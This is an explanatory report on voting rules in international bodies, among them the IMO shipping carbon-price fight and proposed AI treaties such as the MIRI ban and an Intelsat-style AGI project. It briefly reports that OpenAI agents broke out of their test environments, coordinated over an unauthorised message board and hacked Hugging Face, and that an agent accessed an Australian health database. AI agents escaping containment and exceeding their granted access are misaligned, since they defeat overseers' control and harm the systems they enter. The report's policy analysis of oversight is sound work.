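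The procedure may still deter cheating, since no member can count on the council to protect it. But nobody knows whether a great power would open a secret site at a rival's request. In 1998, after the United States had joined the convention, Congress passed an implementing law that lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The convention gives the United States no such veto, so a refusal would break the treaty, but the other members could not force it to let inspectors in.

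### Tacit acceptance and the shipping carbon price

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, began using tacit acceptance because governments were too slow to approve changes they didn't particularly oppose. Under its early treaties, an amendment usually took effect only after two thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Members adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but too few parties accepted them for any to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*. Under tacit acceptance, amendments generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

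The *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986* (acts.co.za, 1986) contains the text of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Under MARPOL, two thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt a change to a technical annex. They set a date at least ten months away, and the change counts as accepted on that date unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage, have objected. Six months after acceptance, the change binds every party except those that have declined it or said they must first expressly approve it.

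For example, in October 2016 IMO members adopted a system for collecting data on ships' fuel consumption. The resolution set 1 September 2017 as the acceptance date, and the rule took effect on 1 March 2018 without any government having to ratify it.

A plan to charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions was far more contentious. Under the Net-Zero Framework, ships would have had to cut emissions per unit of fuel energy by at least 4% in 2028 and 30% in 2035, with a stricter second target each year. Owners that missed the easier target would have paid $380 per tonne of excess emissions, and those that missed only the stricter one would have paid $100. According to *Q&A* (Gabbatiss, 2025), researchers at University College London expected this to raise $11–12 billion a year at first. The American delegation walked out of the talks in April 2025. Saudi Arabia called for a vote, and the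 members approved the draft by 63 to 16.

They still had to adopt it formally that October, which required two thirds of the parties to MARPOL's annex on air pollution, according to ENGINE's *US rejects adoption of IMO's Net-Zero Framework*. On 10 October the United States threatened to punish countries that voted for it with measures including tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, AFP's *US threatens to sanction nations that back shipping carbon tax* (2025) reported.

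At the October meeting, the United States also proposed replacing tacit with explicit acceptance, according to *Washington Moves to Weaken IMO Climate Plan with Last-Minute Rule Change* (Wittels, 2025). MARPOL lets its members choose explicit acceptance when they amend an annex. Two thirds of the parties, with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, would then have had to accept the framework before it took effect, so governments that did nothing would have helped its opponents.

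Opponents delayed the framework without needing to change the acceptance rule. On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year, which required only a simple majority. GTR's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal “fading” after talks postponed* reports that the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. S&P Global reported that China, India and Panama, which had supported the framework in April, voted for the delay, while Japan, Greece and Cyprus abstained. Tacit acceptance did not apply, because it starts only after members have adopted a rule.

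It is hard to tell how many governments gave in to American threats and how many had doubts of their own. Greece, for example, has a huge shipping industry that would have paid the charges. Some Pacific island states moved the other way. They had abstained in April because they wanted a stricter plan, but now thought this one was better than nothing.

The framework's prospects have worsened since. In May 2026, the State Department's *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax* (Pigott, 2026) claimed that American diplomats had forced the organisation to negotiate on alternatives. Observers cited in Dialogue Earth's *Global green shipping deal still on course, say advocates* estimated that slightly more than half of the voting countries wanted the framework. After a later working group, observers cited in The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions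 Still Divided* thought that at least two thirds supported some form of central pricing, a looser test than support for the framework itself. On these estimates, supporters could not be sure of winning a vote.

The IMO had reserved 4 December 2026 for the postponed decision on its Net-Zero Framework, but it held no vote and extended its regular committee meeting into that day instead, as *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (Ship & Bunker, 2026) reported. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) quotes the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, as saying that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification. His concern was reasonable, since governments would have to apply the rules to their own ships. But waiting for unity also meant that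 determined opponents could delay a decision in a body where they had no veto.

The members approved an outline for a new legal text instead. It drops the two sets of targets for now and gives no figures for the new ones, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Shipping companies that missed their targets could invest in cleaner shipping and keep the returns, rather than pay into a fund as the old plan would have required. Tonga said the outline was "simply delaying the major fights til the next session". Talks resume in April 2027, with another important meeting in October. Any charge would start in 2029 at the earliest, and ships might first have to comply in 2030, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*.

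### The trade-off between veto and exit

A government without a veto can still refuse to join, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. It can ignore the result, as Russia and China have done with the sanctions on Iran, or leave, as Japan left the whaling commission. Two thirds of the IMO's members can amend its founding convention, but a member that objects can withdraw on the day the amendment takes effect, according to the text in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*. A powerful state can also stay and pressure the other voters, as the United States did over the carbon price.

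Sceptics conclude that removing a veto from the rules does not reduce the power of the states that held it. In their view, negotiators can create either a body that acts without the great powers or one that includes them but often cannot act.

Giving a powerful state a veto does not guarantee that it will join. The United States rejected the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea partly because other members could have outvoted it on seabed mining. In 1994 governments rewrote those rules to reserve a council seat for the United States and let it and a few allies block decisions, but the Senate still has not approved the treaty.

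Giving members benefits that outsiders don't get can help keep states in an agreement. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to stop trading some chemicals with countries outside it. American chemical companies feared losing exports and lobbied for the treaty, which the Senate approved in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Trade helped bring the United States into a treaty with challenge inspections, but it did not stop Congress from writing the national security exception a year later. In the shipping talks, the US could threaten to restrict access to its own market, which many governments valued more than the framework.

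Opt-outs let a state stay in an agreement while rejecting one rule. They kept most whaling countries in the whaling commission for decades. MARPOL also has an opt-out, but it would not have resolved the American objection to the carbon price. Most ships that carry goods to and from the United States fly other countries' flags and would have paid anyway. Even American ships would have had to comply in many foreign ports, because MARPOL requires its parties not to treat outsiders' ships more favourably. In arms control, opt-outs would exempt too much rather than too little, because a state would be most likely to use one for the weapons that worried its neighbours most.

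States may accept majority decisions more easily if those decisions cover only technical questions. The IMO's record on ship safety supports this, as do the adjustments under the Montreal Protocol. But it is hard to decide what counts as technical. Supporters presented the IMO's carbon price as part of a fuel standard, while the Trump administration called it a tax by an "unaccountable UN organisation". Ship & Bunker reported that by late 2026 several delegations were arguing that compulsory payments did not belong in MARPOL's air pollution annex. Russia had made a similar objection in 2018, when the chemical weapons organisation's members gave its staff the power to name attackers. Narrow delegation works well for routine updates, but if a majority uses it to go further, states may withdraw the consent it depends on.

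Powerful states have been most willing to give up the veto over inspections and findings, as long as another body decides on punishment. Molotov's concession in December 1946 was an early sign of this. In 1957, eleven years after rejecting the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union became a founding member of the IAEA. The agency's board can find a state in breach by majority vote, as it has done with Iran, but it leaves sanctions to the Security Council, where Moscow has a veto. This arrangement has lasted almost seventy years, but it does not ensure that a finding has consequences.

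Snapback went further, because Russia and China agreed in advance to give up their veto over the return of sanctions. But the sanctions were on Iran, not on themselves, and the procedure would last only ten years. When the Europeans triggered it about seven weeks before it was due to expire, Russia and China refused to accept the result.

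## What can the existing international AI bodies decide?

No international AI body can yet inspect a state or find it in breach, although governments now discuss AI often. In the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Most of the bodies governments have created can only study, discuss or test AI. The Security Council could impose rules on unwilling states, but the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, can each veto them.

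### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and researchers. Both cover only non-military AI.

The panel has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. The Secretary-General picked them from more than 2,600 candidates after an open call, and their appointment required the Assembly's approval. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and none can work for the UN.

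The United States opposed the appointments in February 2026, and its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States and with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Objections from the United States alone had emptied the WTO's appeal court, but the Assembly can appoint by majority, so the United States could not block the appointments.

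The panel writes one main report a year and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe risks and options but cannot tell governments what to do. Governments do not have to approve the text, so the panel can publish a conclusion that the United States or China dislikes, though neither has to accept it. On the UN's climate panel, governments approve the summary of each major report line by line, which lets them soften a finding but also makes it harder for them to disown it later.

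In September 2026 the panel published a brief on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It described how a swarm of agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments that July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An independent account like this is useful when the company involved is also the main source of information. But the panel has no authority to make binding decisions, demand a company's records or enter a data centre, and it cannot report a state to the Security Council, as the IAEA's board can.

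The Global Dialogue cannot bind anyone either. The resolution set its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026, alongside an existing UN conference on AI, and its second for New York in 2027. Each meeting formally produces a summary by the two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Governments do not negotiate the summary, so no delegation could block the one from Geneva, but it only records views.

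This may change slightly in 2027. The co-chairs of the Dialogue's second meeting are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which would feed into a wider UN review of digital policy. These would not be a treaty, but they would be the first text from the Dialogue that governments had to agree on, so a reluctant government would have a reason to start bargaining over the wording.

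### The Security Council

France used its presidency of the Security Council to call a ministerial briefing on frontier AI for 23 September 2026. The Council had discussed AI before, but the Center on International Cooperation describes this meeting as the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

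Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position. Neither government had to vote, because the meeting was a briefing, where participants hear speakers and make statements.

The UN Security Council has more legal power than any other body that deals with AI. Under the UN Charter of 1945, it can declare a situation a threat to international peace, order sanctions and authorise force. All UN members must carry out its decisions. But such a decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

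The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so nine members can put AI on the agenda even if the United States or China objects, but they cannot act against either country. On the day of the September meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. If Australia had asked the Council to order the United States to restrain its AI companies, the United States could have vetoed the order. The Charter requires a state to abstain from voting on a dispute to which it is a party, but only when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement, not when it is imposing sanctions or other enforcement measures.

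The Council could therefore take enforcement action against a company or government in a country without a veto or a protector on the Council, but not against the states where most frontier AI comes from.

The Security Council could be more useful for making rules that all five permanent members want. In resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in 2004, the Council ordered every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution might require every state to stop such groups from using AI to build those weapons. It would bind nearly every country at once, without ratification. The permanent members would also be protecting themselves, which is why they could agree in 2004. Kratsios's speech suggests that the current American government would resist anything broader.

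Even then, the Council would need someone to tell it when a state had broken the rule. On nuclear matters it can rely on the findings of the IAEA's inspectors and board, but it has no equivalent for AI.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in May 2024, under President Biden, and then did not meet on the subject again for more than two years. Xiao (2026) called this gap remarkable given the pace of the technology, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Because neither government had committed to regular meetings, the talks could lapse without either one walking out or announcing an end to them.

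President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry said that the two countries' trade negotiators, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, set up the dialogue under existing trade talks and held a first session during meetings on 20–23 September, as Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported. The two governments announced the result a few days later, after Xi's visit to Washington.

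They published separate statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted side by side.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
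| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |
| Duty to notify | None stated | None stated |

The obvious difference is that the US says "superintelligence" and China says "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a channel for superintelligence incidents, read literally, would cover very little that has happened so far. But the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general. The White House said that both sides had agreed to adopt it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and continued to write "AI". The disagreement is probably harmless, since both governments seem to mean the same technology.

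The more important details are missing from both texts. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an incident could mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

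#### What an incident might be

The channel might be for incidents like the one in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. If such agents entered an American or Chinese power grid, the victim might reasonably suspect a deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how one government would then reassure the other. A prompt call could help, though the government receiving it would still have to decide whether to believe it.

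Experts interviewed by VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, suggested several thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly.

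A low threshold would produce many alerts and reveal more about each country's companies, while a high one would protect secrets but might delay the call until the damage was obvious. Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, so that it had warnings to pass on. He thought the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff.

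#### The November meeting in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release and ways to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said that either side should be able to send a prompt warning, not that it would have to.

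Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI and an "action plan" for the wider relationship, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The published accounts contain no definition of an incident, no named contact points and no duty to notify.

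The main news about AI came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that he described the agreement both as involving humans in "any military decisions" that AI makes and as letting no "major military operation" begin without a human. The second description is much narrower, since it would let an autonomous weapon choose targets once a person had ordered the operation.

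No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Xinhua's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", a broader hope that does not mention military operations. Without a shared text, neither government could show that the other had broken the agreement.

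The leaders' meeting was separate from the AI dialogue. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next session and that their teams had been working on its agenda and participants.

#### Two members, two vetoes

The dialogue has no published voting rule, and one would make little difference because, as in the Standing Consultative Commission, there are only two members and both must agree. If Washington wants the theft of a model to count as an incident and Beijing does not, the default is no agreed definition. Either government can also prevent a meeting by staying away, as China did with the military maritime talks in 2022.

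Either government can send a warning through the incident channel without the other's consent, so the channel could be useful even if the dialogue produces no other agreement. But a government embarrassed by an accident can stay silent, and a government that receives a warning can decline to answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his US counterpart.

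The link to trade creates another risk, because the same two officials lead the trade talks and the AI dialogue, and a breakdown in one could easily stop the other. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, and China threatened to retaliate. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal as tests of the improved relationship. The officials' seniority is an advantage, though, because they can take a problem straight to the two presidents.

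Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results from September might be close to the most that US-China relations allow. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, are more hopeful and recommend a standing mechanism with regular meetings and a narrow scope. For now, the dialogue cannot bind either country unless both agree to a commitment, and neither has published a commitment beyond talking and setting up the channel.

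### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The first signatories included the EU, Britain and the United States. China has not signed.

This convention is the first AI agreement intended to be legally binding on countries in several regions. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, and takes effect about three months later. The EU's ratification would count towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a Council of Europe member. The convention had not entered into force by the end of 2025, more than a year after it opened for signature.

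Parties to the convention must make sure that AI systems used by public authorities respect human rights, and must give people ways to challenge decisions that seriously affect them. For private companies, each government can either apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". Two governments could therefore ratify the same text and impose very different duties on their AI developers.

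The exemptions also remove much of what an arms control body would want to examine:

- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still comply with international law.
- Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

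The exception for risky testing could matter for frontier AI, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time. But each government would decide when its own companies' tests were risky enough for the exception to apply.

Once the convention is in force, its members will meet in a conference of the parties, which must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus. The conference can recommend how to interpret the convention, exchange information, help settle disputes and consider amendments. Within two years of joining, and at intervals after that, governments must send it a report on what they have done. It will have no inspectors or power to punish.

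Unlike the Montreal Protocol's members, the conference cannot tighten the rules on its own authority. The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's main decision-making body, must approve any amendment, and every party must then accept it. Each party will therefore be able to veto changes to a text that negotiators finished in 2024. This matters less than it would for a list of chemicals or a limit on computing power, because the convention is worded broadly and principles such as transparency go out of date more slowly. But the broad wording also gives developers little guidance on what they must do before releasing a dangerous model.

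### The network of testing institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Ten members launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members dropped "AI safety institutes" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

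The network's founding text is a short mission statement that creates no legal obligations and sets no voting rule. Members choose which projects to join, and an institute that declines a joint test cannot stop the others from going ahead. This makes the network harder to stall than a consensus body, but its conclusions are not binding.

Most of its work is on testing methods. In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the result. A later exercise, in 2025, tested agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information. An agent takes many steps to complete a task, so the testers had to judge its actions along the way as well as its final answer.

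Any future agreement that limits what models can do would depend on institutes getting consistent test results. If two institutes test the same model and get different results, a government accused of breaking the limit can cite the result it prefers. Missile treaties had the same problem with terms such as "tested in an ABM mode".

The network cannot require a company to hand over a model. An institute usually gets access because the developer agrees or national law requires it. The EU's AI Office, which belongs to the network, can demand information from companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU and can evaluate the models itself. The European Commission can fine companies that break the law. These powers come from the EU's AI Act and don't extend to the network or its other members.

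### Powers compared

Only the Security Council can bind a state to a particular rule that the state has not agreed to. The table shows what each body's founding text or published terms allow it to do.

| Body | Advise | Set standards | Inspect | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Yes, through reports | No | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Yes, through co-chairs' summaries | No | No | No |
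| Security Council | Yes | Binding, with 9 votes and no veto | Can order inspections, with 9 votes and no veto | Yes, with 9 votes and no veto |
| US-China dialogue | Yes, each government to the other | Only if both agree | No | No |
| Council of Europe conference of the parties, once the convention is in force | Yes, including on interpretation | Can propose amendments, which every party must accept | No, but reviews governments' reports | No |
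| Network of testing institutes | Yes | Voluntary testing methods | No; members test under their own agreements or laws | No |

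## How would the bodies proposed for frontier AI take decisions?

Researchers, companies and governments have proposed several new international bodies to oversee frontier AI, some with power to inspect data centres or stop a developer from training a model. Most proposals describe what the body should do but leave its voting rule to later negotiators. Two include draft treaty text detailed enough to show how many votes a decision would need. One would stop the development of superintelligence, and the other would have a group of countries build advanced AI together. A third proposal, published in December 2026, is for a standards body that would enforce its rules through trade.

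### A treaty against superintelligence

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AI far more capable than people would probably kill us all. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban the development of such systems and create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to enforce the ban. Its drafters say that they are not policymakers or experts in international law and that their numbers are guesses.

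The agency has the usual three organs. A conference of all the parties meets at least once a year, and a technical secretariat under a director-general does the monitoring. An executive council of 15 members sits between them. Five seats are reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the conference elects the other ten members from across the world's regions. Each council member has one vote, so the permanent members have no veto.

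The table assumes that all 15 council members vote.

| Decision | Votes needed | How many can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Order a challenge inspection | 8 of 15 | 8 |
| Find a party in violation | 8 of 15 | 8 |
| Change a technical limit | 8 of 15 | 8 |
| Appoint or recall the director-general | 10 of 15 | 6 |
| Exempt a class of AI from the training limits | 10 of 15 | 6 |
| Amend the treaty | Every party | 1 |

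The five permanent members, voting together, would need three allies to stop an inspection and one to stop an exemption. But the council also needs two thirds of its members present to do business, so the permanent members could get around the majority rule by staying away with one ally. That would leave only nine members, too few to vote on anything. Such a boycott would be harder to organise than Russia's absence from the New START commission, which needed only one government.

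The draft sets a quorum of more than half the parties for the conference but no voting threshold for its decisions. This is a large gap, because the conference adopts the budget, elects most of the council and revises the annexes. The text is consistent with either a simple majority or consensus. The conference can revise an annex only if the council first recommends the change, so a council majority can keep a revision from reaching the conference.

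#### Changing the limits

The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic sums a computer performs. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twenty times the higher limit. A government must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ to the agency before they start. Clusters of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must be in declared buildings that the agency can monitor. A set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

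Suppose researchers discover a method that trains an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing. If waiting would be a security risk, the director-general could lower the limit above which training is banned from 10²⁴ to 10²³ the same day. The new limit would last 30 days. To keep it longer, the council would try for 24 hours to reach consensus and, failing that, decide by a majority of those present and voting. If only seven of 15 votes were in favour, the old limit would return. The draft has no rule on whether the director-general could then impose the lower limit again.

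By comparison, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took about 20 months to add the Novichok agents to their schedules. The ISIA's procedure would be much faster because one official could act before the governments vote. No single government could undo the change, but a tied vote would defeat it.

Under the draft, a slow secretariat could let a training run go ahead by accident but keep a chip factory closed. If the agency does not respond to a reported training run within 30 days, the run counts as approved. The agency can, however, extend that period as often as it likes by giving notice, and the government concerned can only appeal to the director-general or the council. By contrast, factories that the agency cannot monitor must stop producing AI chips, and owners must switch off chips whose use it cannot verify.

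#### Inspections and force

A challenge inspection under this draft needs a majority of the council in favour, so an abstention would count against it, as under the test ban treaty but not the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft doesn't bar the accuser or the accused from voting. After approval, the accused government has 24 hours to admit the inspectors, but it also has to approve the members of the team. The agency is supposed to keep lists of acceptable inspectors ready, but the draft has no provision for a government that accepts nobody.

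A party with credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence may take the harshest measures, called "Protective Actions", without a vote. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing a data centre, and the target may be a country that never joined the treaty. Except in an emergency, the party should first try milder measures such as sanctions. The council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise a state that acted without good reason. Neither the council nor any government can veto enforcement, so each state decides for itself whether to use force. The draft treaty relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which many international lawyers would not extend to an attack on a data centre.

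#### Amending and leaving

Members formally consider an amendment to the main text only if a third of the parties support it, and every party must then accept it. If the council recommends an amendment, silence for 90 days counts as consent, but a single rejection still defeats it. Changes to the voting procedures count as amendments, so any one government could preserve majority voting in the council indefinitely.

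A party can withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, a condition common in arms control treaties. It must give 12 months' notice, twice as long as under the ABM Treaty. During that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment under the agency's supervision. After leaving, it can still be a target of Protective Actions. Unlike the United States when it left the ABM Treaty, a state leaving this treaty would first have to give up the means to build what the treaty bans.

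The agency would depend on contributions based on the UN's scale, under which the United States and China together now pay about 42 per cent of the regular budget. The council could cap each share. MIRI researchers published another draft agreement in November 2025, centred on a coalition that the United States and China would lead.

### A shared project modelled on Intelsat

Forethought, the research group that surveyed voting rules in international organisations, has also sketched an organisation that would build advanced AI instead of banning it. It would aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Members would stop training the most advanced models on their own and invest in a joint project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. The author, who calls the idea "Intelsat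 for AGI" after the satellite organisation, presents it as tentative and says he has become less sure that such a project is desirable.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four have essential parts of the chip industry. The list omits Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, so that China is more likely to join later. Countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on a board of governors, and their votes would depend on their equity.

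| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries that keep to the rules, whether or not they join | 10% | Unclear |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone and could block anything the others wanted. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). They include which company builds the system, when to deploy a model, whether to release it for anyone to copy, and what limits to place on the values it is trained to follow.

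How much this protects the other members depends on which equity is counted. If all of it carried votes, the nine founders together would have 67 per cent, barely above two thirds, so the United States would need nearly all the other founders, or some of the later investors, to pass a major decision. But if companies bought the whole 23 per cent, that equity would carry no votes. If the organisation then counted only the remaining 77 points, the United States would hold 52 of them, or 67.5 per cent, which is a two-thirds majority by itself.

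The founders' separate approval would then be the only thing stopping Washington from making the most important decisions alone. The main proposal requires that approval, but the draft treaty text in the appendix omits it. Four founders could block a major decision under the main proposal, but they might not be able to block anything under the appendix. Negotiators would have to settle both points before the smaller countries could know what they were signing.

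A reader on the website LessWrong objected that the plan would amount to a permanent world dictatorship by the "Five Eyes", the five English-speaking founders. The reader was wrong to attribute the 67 per cent to those five, since it belongs to all nine, but right that the United States would control ordinary decisions. The author replies that the United States would probably refuse to accept less control, and that the most likely alternative is an American project in which no other country has a vote.

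#### Who sets the training limit

Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside it. This limit is a thousand times the one in the treaty against superintelligence, since the two proposals have nearly opposite aims. The organisation could change the limit as it learned more. The list of major decisions includes amending the treaty but not changing this limit, so a simple majority would probably be enough. The United States could then raise or lower the limit for everyone.

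The proposal also includes physical checks in case the United States tries to take over the project. Half of the computing would be in other founders' countries. The project would split the encryption key to the finished model so that nobody could use the model unless two thirds of the founders agreed, if engineers could make this work. The leaders of all the founders would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres, so a country with 2 per cent of the votes might have more influence through a switch than through the board. The author doubts that Washington would accept such switches and suggests that each founder might instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

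#### What happened to Intelsat's interim agreement

Intelsat's founders signed an interim agreement in August 1964. The American company Comsat, which represented the United States, began with 61 per cent of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.6 per cent however many countries joined. Other governments accepted this partly because the agreement committed everyone to negotiate permanent terms, with 1970 as the target. The permanent agreement, signed in 1971 and in force from February 1973, limited each member to 40 per cent of the votes, so the United States lost its majority.

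The AGI proposal borrows this method. Its first terms are interim, and members must agree on permanent ones within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. This lets a small group start quickly without permanently deciding who controls the technology.

Intelsat's history is encouraging, since the United States, the dominant member, gave up its majority in a later negotiation. But the interim agreement stayed in force until the permanent one replaced it, so delay kept the Americans in control for about three extra years. The AGI proposal has no withdrawal clause and no rule for missed deadlines. If the old terms continued after a missed deadline, the United States would have the same reason to delay, and probably a stronger one. Its Intelsat partners supplied ground stations and telephone traffic that it could not do without, whereas a country with AGI might need its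 partners much less.

### A standards body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force

Robert Trager, who helps direct an AI governance programme at Oxford, thinks the United States and China are unlikely to sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI soon. In a Foreign Affairs article of December 2026, he proposes a body that governments could found within months by issuing a declaration (Trager 2026). It would write safety standards for countries to put into their own laws, certify the countries that did so and name those that did not. Its members would refuse to trade AI technology with badly regulated countries.

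The standards might ban the release of models that pose serious biological risks, or require independent safety tests and close supervision when AI systems develop their own successors. The body's staff could read a country's laws to see whether developers had to report accidents, and companies that rent out computing power could report suspicious activity, much as banks do. The body would not send inspectors into companies. Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) had proposed an earlier version of certification, in which a country might have to restrict its AI trade with uncertified countries to be certified itself. Each new member would then make it more expensive for other countries to stay out.

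#### How the Task Force decides

The model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The leaders of the G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. Its membership has since grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its standards. According to Trager, it adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

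All the members meet three times a year in a plenary, which works by consensus. In June 2025 they "found consensus" on a revised standard for payments, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Endorses New International Payments Standards*. A country reaches one of the FATF's lists in several steps:

1. A team of assessors from other countries examines its laws and how well they work. The members discuss the report and adopt it, as they did for Canada and Türkiye in June 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Action Task Force's June 2026 Working Group and Plenary* (2026).
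2. If the ratings are poor enough, a review group looks at the case, and the country usually gets a year to improve.
3. If it does not improve enough, the members can put it on the "grey list" and give it a plan with deadlines.
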